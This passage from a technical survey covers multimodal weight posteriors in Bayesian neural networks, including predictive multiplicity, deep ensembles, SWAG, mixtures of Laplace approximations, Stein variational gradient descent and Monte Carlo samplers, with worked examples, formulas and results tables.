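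A Gaussian around $w=1$ with a standard deviation of 0.1 predicts about $0.48\pm0.04$ at $x=0.5$. More examples at whole numbers would narrow this interval but give no evidence for one weight over the other. Averaging the two modes equally gives a mean of zero and an epistemic variance of 0.23, because the data don't determine the sign.

Wiese and colleagues looked for such modes in tanh networks with three hidden units. They sampled the posterior for two synthetic datasets and used an algorithm to map equivalent parameter settings onto one another. For one dataset, a single mode remained, which a Laplace approximation should recover. For the other, three modes remained, each representing a different curve through the data. The researchers attribute the three modes to the network's limited capacity, so larger networks may not have the same number.

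Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, made larger networks tractable by restricting the inner layers to a fixed list of settings $\Theta_1,\dots,\Theta_J$. Bayesian linear regression then gives the exact posterior for the last layer, and the prediction is a mixture of $J$ Gaussians:

$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}P(\Theta_j\mid\mathcal D)\;\mathcal N\bigl(y;\,m_j(x),\,s_j^2(x)\bigr).$$

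Among 200,000 random settings of a two-layer ReLU network, the number with non-negligible weight varied greatly. For some networks with ten inputs, up to 98 per cent of the settings had weights above one in a million. With more inputs, a single setting often dominated when there were about as many training examples as hidden units.

A random list could easily miss good settings, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 settings with identical training likelihood, without using permutations or rescaling. One of their methods uses the fact that ReLU units output zero for every negative input. Changing a unit's negative input while keeping it negative does not affect the training outputs, but the same change to the network can alter its outputs for other data. These settings made distinct predictions at new inputs, even for network sizes where the random list had produced a single dominant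 setting. The spread of these predictions did not shrink when the network and the training set grew in proportion.

The peaks in such a mixture may come from restricting the prior to a list of settings. Fisher and Marzouk acknowledge that a continuous prior could fill the gaps between the peaks and leave one broad peak. Even then, an approximation built on one good setting would understate the uncertainty.

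Different functions that fit the training data equally well don't always form separate modes. Suppose two input features are equal in every training example and the model is $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. The data determine only the sum $w_1+w_2$, so with a Gaussian prior the posterior is a long ridge with a single peak. Functions that use only one of the features lie along this ridge, and a single Gaussian with correlated weights covers them all.

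### Averaging predictions or weights

The model $f(x)=w_1w_2x$ fits the single training example $x=1$, $y=1$ with weights $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$. Both settings give $f(x)=x$, and so does the average of their predictions. The average of their weights is $(0,0)$, which predicts zero for every input. In the sine model, the average weight is $1+\pi$, which predicts $-0.84$ at $x=1$, where both original weights predict $0.84$. Bayesian model averaging therefore has to average predictions rather than weights.

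Averaging weights can help within one mode. *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) averages the weights from the last few passes of a single training run to look for a better point estimate in that mode.

A fitted distribution can also end up between modes. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ has its centre near $(0,0)$, where the model fits the data poorly. *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries* (2024) prevents this by averaging the approximate posterior over all permutations of the hidden units. In its experiments, this method fit the posterior better and made better predictions than mean-field variational inference. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) instead fixes some weights so the units are no longer interchangeable. Both methods address copies of the same function, so neither would by itself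 find the sine model's other solution.

### Height, mass and the choice of coordinates

MAP estimation uses the highest peak of the posterior, whereas model averaging weights each peak by its probability mass. If one peak has height 2 and width 0.1 and another has height 1 and width 1, their masses are in the ratio 0.2 to 1. The MAP estimate is then at the narrow peak, which holds only a sixth of the total mass. If the narrow peak gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the broad one gives it 0.1, the MAP prediction is 0.9 and the model average is about 0.23.

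Egéa, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-modal Laplace based sampling*, place a Gaussian at each of $K$ peaks. If peak $k$ has height $h_k$ and curvature matrix $A_k$, its share of the mass is

$$c_k=\frac{h_k\,(\det A_k)^{-1/2}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}h_j\,(\det A_j)^{-1/2}}.$$

The determinant multiplies the widths in all directions, so small differences compound. A peak twice as high as another but 1 per cent narrower in each of 1,000 directions has less than a ten-thousandth of the other's mass. Egéa and colleagues prove that the mixture approaches the true distribution as the amount of data grows, if there are finitely many peaks and each stays sharply curved in every direction. Networks with many redundant weights are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

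The highest peak also depends on how the modeller writes the weights. For the event that occurred in its only trial, the posterior density was $2\nu$, with its peak at $\nu=1$. Now describe the same beliefs in terms of the logit $u=\log\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$. A density has to keep the probability of each interval the same, so it picks up a factor $d\nu/du$:

$$p(u\mid\mathcal D)=2\nu\,\frac{d\nu}{du}=2\nu^2(1-\nu).$$

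This density peaks at $\nu=2/3$. In terms of $\nu^2$, the factor is $1/(2\nu)$ and the density is flat, so it has no peak. The posterior average gives the event a probability of $2/3$ in all three cases because the integral includes the same factor. Maximum likelihood gives $\nu=1$ in all three because the likelihood is not a density over $\nu$, so changing variables does not multiply it by a factor.

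Peak widths also depend on the coordinates. In the model $w_1w_2x$, the settings $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ give the same function, but the likelihood's largest curvature is about 50 times as large at the second. A Gaussian fitted from the curvature can therefore give different uncertainty for the same function, depending on which setting it is centered on. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* addresses this dependence for ReLU networks.

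### Training runs that disagree

In practice, people notice multiple solutions when they retrain a network and some of its answers change. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers call disagreement between such models on individual cases predictive multiplicity or the Rashomon effect. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) explains that a decision about a person may be arbitrary if an equally good model would have given another answer.

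Pairwise disagreement is the share of model pairs that give an input different labels. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) also uses the prediction range, the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities the models give. The earlier networks A and B gave class 1 probabilities of 0.99 and 0.05, so their range is 0.94.

Accuracy alone says little about how much two models disagree. Two classifiers that are each right 90 per cent of the time can agree on everything or disagree on up to 20 per cent of inputs. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes a more precise relation that holds for well-calibrated ensembles. For one input, let $q_c$ be the share of training runs that predict class $c$. Two random runs disagree with probability $1-\sum_cq_c^2$. If class $c$ is correct with probability $q_c$, a random run is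 wrong with probability

$$\sum_cq_c(1-q_c)=1-\sum_cq_c^2 .$$

When the share of training runs predicting each class matches how often that class is correct, the expected disagreement between two runs equals the error rate. Two such networks with 90 per cent accuracy therefore disagree on about 10 per cent of inputs. On unfamiliar inputs, the shares may no longer match the true frequencies, and all the runs can make the same mistake.

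*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50 per cent among models of similar accuracy. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set gives a conflicting label, so it can be much higher than the disagreement between two typical models. Initial weights were the main source of disagreement when all the random parts of training varied at once. Fort and colleagues had also found that initial weights mattered more than the order of the training examples. When they kept both fixed, runs on a graphics processor still gave slightly different predictions.

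*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) describes three ways to reduce disagreement between models without averaging: correcting training labels that no good model can reproduce, using validation data to remove local biases, and reconciling pairs of models that disagree near a test input. In the paper's experiments, these steps reduced disagreement while accuracy stayed competitive. Consistent answers are useful to someone who must make a single decision, but agreement reached without new evidence would hide the shortage of data that the disagreement had revealed.

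### New starts and nearby samples

There is little reason to look for other modes unless separate training runs disagree more than samples around one solution do. Fort and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10, using three convolutional networks with test accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 per cent. They trained each design from several random starts and generated variations of each trained network by four methods: dropout, steps in random directions, and two kinds of Gaussian fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training.

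The weights of independently trained networks were almost at right angles to one another. Networks with very different weights can still compute the same function, so the researchers also compared predictions. Networks from the same run made similar predictions throughout training, and the variations made predictions close to those of the solution they came from. Networks from different starting points disagreed much more.

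The table gives results for photographs of house numbers, which were unfamiliar to the networks. Each row compares five networks. Like the epistemic term, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the networks' predictions lie from their average.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Independent random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
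| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 |

Sampling more widely around one solution would produce more disagreement but less accurate networks, so Fort and colleagues plotted disagreement against accuracy. Independent runs gave a better trade-off between the two, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. The independently trained networks still shared many errors. Two networks with 90 per cent accuracy on ten classes would disagree on about 19 per cent of inputs if their errors were independent, and the trained networks disagreed less than this.

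Laurent and colleagues repeated the comparison at a larger scale, with 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The epistemic term for pairs of networks hardly varied on familiar images, so training was extremely unlikely to produce two nearly identical functions, which agrees with Fort's result. Laurent's results for single-mode methods were more mixed. The table gives the epistemic term on both sets of images.

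| Method | CIFAR-100 images | House numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, one network | 0.06 | 0.10 | 69.3% |
| Dropout, ten networks | 0.24 | 0.77 | 75.5% |
| Laplace, one network | 0.31 | 0.71 | 70.7% |
| Laplace, ten networks | 0.51 | 1.28 | 75.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.27 | 0.90 | 75.9% |

A single-mode method can produce a lot of disagreement. Networks sampled from the Laplace approximation around one network disagreed nearly as much as the ensemble's members on unfamiliar images and slightly more on familiar ones, but the approximation was about 5 points less accurate than the ensemble.

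The researchers also ranked the methods by how closely their weights matched an estimate of the posterior, and deep ensembles came first. But the estimate consisted of 1,000 independently trained networks, and a deep ensemble is a sample from that same collection. It would therefore match well even if the collection did not resemble the true posterior.

### Isolated peaks or a connected region

Fort's comparison suggests separate peaks, each with its own function. However, 2018 work on mode connectivity by Garipov and colleagues and by Draxler and colleagues found that a curved path of low loss joins two trained networks, even though the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. Fort and colleagues built such a path and found that predictions changed along it while accuracy stayed almost constant. Networks at different points were therefore about equally accurate but computed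 different functions.

Spare units make such paths possible. Adding a second unit to the model $w_1w_2x$ gives $f(x)=(w_1v_1+w_2v_2)x$. Suppose $(w_1,v_1)=(1,1)$ and $(w_2,v_2)=(1,0)$, so that only the first unit contributes to the output. If $v_1$ falls to 0 while $v_2$ rises to 1 at the same rate, the output stays at $x$ but now comes from the second unit. The first unit no longer affects the output, so $w_1$ can move from 1 to $-1$. Then $v_1$ can move to $-1$ while $v_2$ returns to 0, again at the same rate. The first unit has gone from $(1,1)$ to $(-1,-1)$, and the output was $x$ at every step. The original model has no such path, because $w_1$ would have to pass through zero, where the output is zero.

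The prior and the amount of data also affect whether peaks are separate. Return to the model $w_1w_2x$ with its one example, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and prior variance $\tau^2$. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

$$\frac{(1-w_1w_2)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{w_1^2+w_2^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

Consider a network that predicts $w_1w_2x$, fitted to the single example $x=1$, $y=1$, with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and an independent zero-mean Gaussian prior of variance $\tau^2$ on each weight. If $\tau^2>\sigma^2$, the negative log posterior has two minima, at $w_1=w_2=\pm\sqrt{1-\sigma^2/\tau^2}$. With a narrower prior, they merge into one at $(0,0)$. For $\sigma^2=0.1$ and $\tau^2=1$, the posterior density at $(0,0)$ is 1.7 per cent of its value at the peaks, so a sampler could cross from one peak to the other. Ten copies of the same example would reduce that ratio to about $5\times10^{-22}$.

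In *Connecting the Dots*, Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024) plotted the posterior of a similar network with a nonlinear hidden unit and saw that the prior linked some regions that had looked separate. They stress that the sampler also matters, because two modes are separate in practice if the sampler can't cross between them.

Some researchers suspect that most of the apparent separation between modes comes from permutations, and that reordering one network's units to match another's would put both solutions in the same basin. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* describes supporting evidence from Rossi and colleagues (2023), who aligned two independently fitted approximate posteriors by permutation. They could then move in a straight line from one to the other without making the approximation worse.

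Even if the hypothesis is correct, the disagreement that Fort and colleagues measured would be just as large after alignment, because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change its predictions. The hypothesis would mean that a sampler might reach the functions of two disagreeing networks from one start, but a narrow Gaussian around either one would still be inadequate.

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested how far a sampler can move through the posterior. They used 512 specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on a 20-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10 and a text classifier for IMDB film reviews. The CIFAR-10 run took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. They ran three chains, each a long sequence of samples starting from different random weights.

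The statistic $\hat R$ compares the variance of all the chains pooled together with the average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means that one chain shows about as much variety as all of them. $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test inputs and 98 per cent of those on IMDB. For the same total computation, two or three chains did only slightly better than one. Some individual weights had a very large $\hat R$, so the chains had covered different parts of weight space even where their predictions matched.

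Izmailov and colleagues conclude that the posterior contains connected regions with many different functions, since a chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks. When they plotted the density on a plane through three samples from one chain, the samples appeared to lie on separate peaks, although the chain had moved between them by a route outside the plane. These findings support going beyond a Gaussian around one solution, but weaken the argument that one must start from several places.

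In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) re-examined the CIFAR-10 samples using corrupted images. All three chains predicted the same class for 90 per cent of the ordinary test images, but for less than 60 per cent under some corruptions. The chains' accuracy differed by up to 8 per cent on certain corruptions, and one chain was less accurate than the other two on all of them. To measure how much of this came from the limited number of samples, they resampled the first chain with replacement. The resampled versions agreed on more than 94 per cent of images in every test.

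They infer that each chain had explored a different part of the posterior and that further chains would probably find more. But resampling reuses the same draws, so it can't show how far a chain would have moved in a longer run. The chains may have been in separate regions or moving slowly through the same one. Either way, the original finding that one chain covers most predictions holds for ordinary test images but fails for some corrupted ones. Even this sampler, which uses a great deal of compute, gave answers that depended on where it started.

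### One input with several right answers

The word "multimodal" can also describe the answers to a single input. Suppose a model must recover $y$ from $x=y^2$. At $x=1$, both $y=1$ and $y=-1$ are correct. A network trained by squared error learns the average answer, zero, which is wrong. Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026) note in *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* that such problems are common in science, for instance when several physical states would produce the same measurement. This uncertainty is aleatoric, so more data would not remove it. In the sine model, by contrast, one accurate measurement at $x=0.5$ would show which weight was right.

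Averaging over modes of the weight posterior doesn't solve the squared-error problem. Every well-trained member of a deep ensemble would predict zero at $x=1$, so the ensemble would show almost no epistemic uncertainty. Guilhoto and colleagues use mixture density networks, which output several Gaussians, each with its own mean, width and probability, so a single network can represent both correct answers. They argue that deep ensembles generally can't capture this kind of uncertainty, but the limitation comes from what each member is trained to output. An ensemble of mixture density networks could represent both answers and any disagreement among its members about how probable each one is.

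## How can several modes be represented in practice?

A method has to find several modes before it can average over them. Most methods train the network from several random starts and differ in what they add around each solution. Others move through weight space and save weights along the way. Variational inference fits a whole distribution at once, but in its usual form it tends to find only one mode.

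### Why variational inference settles on one mode

Maximizing the variational objective given earlier is the same as minimizing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from the posterior:

$$\text{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(w\mid\mathcal D)\bigr)=\int q(w)\,\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w\mid\mathcal D)}\,dw .$$

The average is over $q$, so regions where $q$ has no probability contribute nothing, even if the posterior has a peak there. The logarithm, and therefore the penalty, is large where $q$ has probability but the posterior has almost none. A Gaussian is therefore penalized little for ignoring a peak but heavily for covering the low-probability region between two peaks.

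Suppose a posterior over one weight consists of two equal Gaussian peaks at $-5$ and $5$, each with standard deviation 1. The table compares a Gaussian that matches one peak with a broad one that matches the posterior's overall mean and variance. The forward divergence swaps $q$ and the posterior in the formula.

| Approximation | Reverse divergence (nats) | Forward divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
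| One peak: mean 5, variance 1 | 0.69 | 24.3 |
| Broad: mean 0, variance 26 | 3.7 | 0.94 |

The reverse divergence favours the single peak, while the forward divergence favours the broad Gaussian. Minimizing the forward divergence would require the same posterior averages that the method is meant to approximate.

Matching only one of $K$ equal, well-separated peaks increases the variational loss by just $\log K$ nats, as with copies of one function. A mixture of Gaussians could match all the peaks, but fitting it would still require finding them.

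### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train $M$ networks of the same design. Each network starts from its own random weights and sees the training examples in its own random order. The loss is a proper scoring rule such as the negative log-likelihood, and training on adversarially altered inputs is optional. The approximate posterior is a set of equal spikes at the $M$ solutions, so the prediction is a plain average:

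$$q(w)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(w-\hat w_m),\qquad p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\hat w_m).$$

The recommended number of networks is five. Training, storing and running $M$ networks takes $M$ times the resources needed for one, though the runs are independent and can happen in parallel. Every network trains on the full dataset. An older technique, bagging, trains each network on a random resample of the examples, which contains only about 63 per cent of the distinct examples. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made the results worse.

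For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance, so the ensemble's prediction is a mixture of Gaussians. For convenience, the method summarises this mixture as one Gaussian with the same mean and total variance. This can discard the information from the separate networks. In the earlier sine model, the two solutions predict 0.48 and $-0.48$ at $x=0.5$. If each has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the summary has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.49. Its density is highest at zero, which is almost five noise standard deviations from either network's prediction.

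### A Gaussian around each solution

A deep ensemble ignores the width of each mode. One remedy is to replace every spike with a Gaussian:

$$q(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M}c_m\,\mathcal N\bigl(w;\,\mu_m,\Sigma_m\bigr),\qquad \sum_m c_m=1 .$$

Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, fit such a Gaussian from the path of training itself. Their method, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), starts from a trained network and continues gradient descent with a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights wander around the solution instead of settling. It keeps running averages of each weight and of its square, which give the mean $\bar w$ and a diagonal covariance $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$. It also stores the last $R$ deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix $D$. A sample from the Gaussian is then

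$$w=\bar w+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2}z_1+\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(R-1)}}\,D\,z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are vectors of independent standard Gaussian numbers. For a network with a million weights and $R=20$, the matrix $D$ has 20 million entries, compared with a trillion in a full covariance matrix. Networks with batch normalization must also recompute their normalization constants for each sample.

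The width of this Gaussian depends on the learning rate, but the posterior does not. Take one weight with loss $\frac12hw^2$, learning rate $\eta$ and random gradient error $\epsilon$ of variance $v$. Under the repeated update $w\leftarrow w-\eta(hw+\epsilon)$, the variance of the weight settles at about $\eta v/(2h)$, so doubling the learning rate doubles the variance. Maddox and colleagues found that the theory linking gradient descent to the posterior relies on assumptions that fail for deep networks, but the fitted Gaussian still closely matched the posterior's shape along the directions they plotted for a 164-layer network.

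*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) presents MultiSWAG, which runs SWAG from several independent starts, gives the Gaussians equal weight and draws 20 networks from each. Five starts thus require 100 networks per prediction. A variant, MultiSWA, uses only the mean of each Gaussian, which reduces the computation per prediction to that of a deep ensemble.

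A mixture of Laplace approximations can be built from a trained ensemble without further training. In *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021) fit a last-layer Laplace approximation to each member. They shrink each member's logits with the square-root formula used for a single Gaussian, apply the softmax and average the probabilities. Prediction needs only one forward pass per member. Far from the data, each member's confidence has an upper bound below 1, and the mixture's confidence stays below a weighted average of these bounds, even if all the members agree.

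They measured the costs for five image classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test set, using one graphics processor.

| Method | Extra time after training | Prediction time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | none | 1.2 s | 11 MB |
| Deep ensemble | none | 3.8 s | 55 MB |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations | 156 s | 4.0 s | 58 MB |
| MultiSWAG | 6,718 s | 114 s | 2,200 MB |

Wilson and Izmailov say that MultiSWAG needs no more training time than a deep ensemble. Their account presumably differs from Eschenhagen's because their collecting phase takes up the end of each planned training run, while Eschenhagen's comparison adds it after training has finished.

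In a large ensemble, the extra Gaussians may not justify even a little extra computation. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) ranked five methods by log predictive density on familiar data, with 1 the best. For single networks, SWAG's average rank was 1.4 and the plain network's was 4.6, but with 20 members, SWAG's was 3.1 and the plain ensemble's was 2.2. They had tuned SWAG's learning rate on held-out data, so a poorly chosen Gaussian width is unlikely to explain the reversal.

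### Several solutions from one training run

A cyclical learning rate tries to collect several solutions without restarting. Within each cycle of $T$ steps, the rate falls from $\eta_0$ towards zero and then jumps back up. A common schedule is

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta_0}{2}\Bigl(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,(t\bmod T)}{T}\Bigr).$$

The large steps at the start of a cycle can move the weights out of their basin, and the small steps at the end let them settle into a solution, which the algorithm saves. A sampling version adds random noise to the updates and saves several settings of the weights near the end of each cycle. The approximate posterior is again a set of equally weighted spikes, one at each saved setting.

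One run of 200 passes through the data with five learning-rate cycles yields five networks, using a fifth of the training computation of five such runs. Memory use and prediction time are the same as for a deep ensemble of five networks. However, each network has only 40 passes to converge, and a jump in the learning rate may not lead to a new basin.

### Networks that repel one another

Stein variational gradient descent trains $M$ networks together and pushes them apart. A kernel $k(w_j,w_i)$, such as $e^{-\|w_j-w_i\|^2/\ell}$ with a chosen length scale $\ell$, measures how close two settings are. The update for network $i$, with step size $\varepsilon$, is

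$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\varepsilon}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Bigl[k(w_j,w_i)\,\nabla\log p(w_j\mid\mathcal D)+\nabla_{w_j}k(w_j,w_i)\Bigr].$$

The first term moves the networks towards higher posterior density. For this kernel, the second term equals $\frac{2}{\ell}(w_i-w_j)\,k(w_j,w_i)$ and points away from network $j$. With one network, the kernel is 1 and its gradient is zero, so the method reduces to MAP training. With several, the repulsion keeps them from all ending at the same peak. Repulsive ensembles also push networks apart, but each network follows its own gradient.

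Training takes about as much compute as training an ensemble, plus a comparison of every pair of networks. The networks must also exchange information at every step, so they can't be trained independently. Distance between weights is a poor measure of diversity, because reordering a network's hidden units can move its weights far away without changing the function it computes. Repulsion between the networks' predictions avoids this problem, but requires choosing the inputs on which to compare them.

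### Sampling from several starts

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo treats the weights as the position of a particle and the negative log posterior as the height of the ground beneath it. Each round begins by drawing a random momentum $r$. The algorithm then follows the particle for a number of small steps, using the gradient as the force. It accepts the end point with probability $\min(1,e^{-\Delta H})$, where $\Delta H$ is the change in the total energy

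$$H(w,r)=-\log p(w\mid\mathcal D)+\tfrac12\|r\|^2 .$$

Exact motion would conserve $H$, so the acceptance test only corrects for the error from the finite step size. With $K$ chains of $S$ samples each, the approximate posterior consists of $KS$ equally weighted point masses.

Each step needs a gradient over the whole training set, which is one reason the CIFAR-10 experiment by Izmailov and colleagues took so much computation. The error in $H$ grows with the number of weights, so larger networks need smaller steps. A chain can also have trouble crossing between peaks. In the earlier model $w_1w_2x$ with ten copies of its example, the density between the peaks was $5\times10^{-22}$ of its maximum, which is an energy barrier of 49 nats. A particle starting at a peak would need a momentum about ten standard deviations from zero to cross it.

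Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, leave the search for modes to ordinary training and start one chain from each member of a deep ensemble. Their sampler gives the particle a constant speed. If $u$ is its direction of travel, a vector of length 1, and $d$ is the number of weights, then

$$dw=u\,dt,\qquad du=(I-uu^\top)\Bigl(\frac{\nabla\log p(w\mid\mathcal D)}{d-1}\,dt+\eta\,dB\Bigr),$$

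where $dB$ is random noise and $\eta$ now sets its strength. The factor $I-uu^\top$ removes any push along the direction of travel, so the gradient and the noise can only turn the particle. For exact motion, the posterior remains the long-run distribution whatever the value of $\eta$.

Each chain runs for 60,000 steps. The first 50,000 tune the step size and the noise and move the chain from the peak into the region that holds most of the probability mass. The last 10,000 are for sampling, and the method keeps every tenth or hundredth setting. It has no acceptance test, so a small error remains, which the tuning is meant to keep below the error from having few samples. The fixed schedule requires 120,000 full gradients per chain, compared with up to about 1.1 million for a self-tuning version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

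For a small network that predicted bicycle rentals, training the ensemble took 5.7 minutes. The new sampler added 5.4 minutes, and the older one added 48.3. The largest network in the study had about 106,000 weights. Prediction can take a lot of computation, because ten chains with 1,000 samples each produce 10,000 networks to run. The chains are also meant to explore only near their starting points. If none crosses into another basin, each starting point contributes an equal share of the samples, regardless of how much posterior mass its basin holds.

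The need for full gradients still rules out large datasets. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples and use the estimation error as the random noise. They prove that this preserves the long-run distribution if the error is equally large in every direction, but not in general. To address this, they keep a running estimate of the error's size for each weight and rescale the coordinates to even out the error.

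They checked this on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers, measuring the squared error in the second moments relative to their natural variance. On one distribution, which had correlated noise, the error was 0.502 for the simple version and 0.055 for the rescaled one, compared with 0.189 for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, an established sampler. On a second distribution, the rescaled version was only slightly better than that sampler, at 0.070 against 0.074. Rescaling each weight separately can't remove correlations between the errors, and the method omits a correction that is strictly necessary when the scales change along the path.

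Networks whose weights can take only a few values, such as $-1$ and $1$, need a different way to cross between modes. *Slithering Through Gaps* (Mohanty and Zhang, 2026) adds heavy-tailed noise to all the weights, draws a permitted setting near the noisy values and applies an acceptance test. A gradient-based sampler then refines the result. The noise allows long jumps that would not come from a gradient, which describes only the immediate surroundings.

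### Weighting modes by their mass

Importance sampling can correct the weights of the modes after the search. Egéa and colleagues use their mixture of Laplace approximations, $q$, as a source of proposals. The algorithm draws settings $w_1,\dots,w_S$ from $q$ and gives each the weight

$$v_s=\frac{p(\mathcal D\mid w_s)\,p(w_s)}{q(w_s)},\qquad p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac{\sum_s v_s\,p(y\mid x,w_s)}{\sum_s v_s}.$$

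The unknown constant $p(\mathcal D)$ cancels. In the earlier example, the posterior had a narrow peak that held a sixth of the mass and gave class 1 a probability of 0.9, and a broad peak that held the rest and gave it 0.1. A method that gives both peaks equal weight predicts 0.5. If half the proposals come from each peak, each proposal from the broad peak gets five times the weight of one from the narrow peak, and the prediction becomes the correct 0.23. The effective sample size, $(\sum_sv_s)^2/\sum_sv_s^2$, is about 69 per cent of the number drawn.

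Egéa and colleagues prove that with their own weights for the peaks, the effective share approaches 100 per cent as the data accumulate, provided that every peak is sharply curved in all directions. They also bound the distance between the mixture and the posterior. The main term of the bound is $13\,d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ times a constant that depends on the shape of the peaks. If that constant is 1, a network with $d = 10^6$ weights would need about $n = 1.7\times10^{20}$ observations to bring this term below 1. The approximation may be good with far fewer observations, but the theorem does not guarantee this for networks of ordinary size.

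Importance sampling can't reveal a peak that the search missed. If the mixture matches one of two equal peaks and has almost no probability near the other, nearly every sample gets the same weight. The effective sample size is then close to its maximum, even though the mixture misses half of the posterior.

### Are deep ensembles Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is right and represents uncertainty about which one, whereas an ensemble combines models to make a more powerful one. Wilson and Izmailov (2021), in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, reply that this contrast applies to other kinds of ensemble, not deep ensembles. The members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture, so if more data leave only one good solution, they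 all converge to it, as the posterior does.

An ensemble can be seen as a way of computing the predictive integral with very few points. If only ten networks can be used, ten samples from one basin would mostly repeat the same function, while solutions from different basins would each add something. A small regression experiment compared an ensemble with samples from a mean-field variational posterior, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as the reference. The ensemble's predictions moved closer to the reference as members were added, but extra variational samples barely helped.

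On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, deep ensembles also matched the predictions of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo much better than mean-field inference did. This second comparison is less reliable because the Monte Carlo chains often disagreed with one another under some corruptions.

A common objection to ensembles is that they weight their members equally, regardless of how much posterior mass each member's basin holds. Wilson and Izmailov answer that training runs end at similar losses in basins of similar shape, so the weights should be nearly equal. Eschenhagen and colleagues found some support for this when they estimated each member's weight from its Laplace approximation and saw minimal variation. But the approximation covered only the last layer, so it measured each basin's width in only a small share of its directions.

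Modes with similar losses can also have very different posterior masses. With 50,000 training examples, a difference of 0.001 nats in the average loss changes the likelihood by a factor of $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$. Unless the basins' widths compensated, exact weighting would give almost all the weight to one ensemble member. Equal weights therefore seem more like a sensible hedge than an estimate of posterior mass.

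A stronger objection is that an ensemble's spread can differ from the posterior's. In the earlier model $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where $x_1=x_2$ in every training example, the posterior variance of $w_1-w_2$ stays at its prior value of $2\tau^2$ however many examples there are. Gradient descent without weight decay never changes $w_1-w_2$, so the ensemble's spread in that direction comes entirely from the random starts. With weight decay, every run ends at $w_1=w_2$, so the spread is zero.

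In a direction that the data determine, all ensemble members reach the same estimate, even though the posterior still has some width. Wilson and Izmailov accept that an ensemble is often a silly approximation when the posterior has one peak, and that adding members does not make it converge to the posterior. They point out that Laplace and most variational methods don't converge either. This is a fair defence of calling ensembles Bayesian, but disagreement between members still doesn't measure posterior variance.

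Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, defend ensembles in another way. Empirical Bayes means learning the prior from the data. Let the variational method choose both the approximate posterior $q$ and the prior $\pi$, with no restriction on either. Its objective satisfies

$$\mathbb E_q\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\bigr]-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\;\le\;\mathbb E_q\bigl[\log p(\mathcal D\mid w)\bigr]\;\le\;\max_w\log p(\mathcal D\mid w).$$

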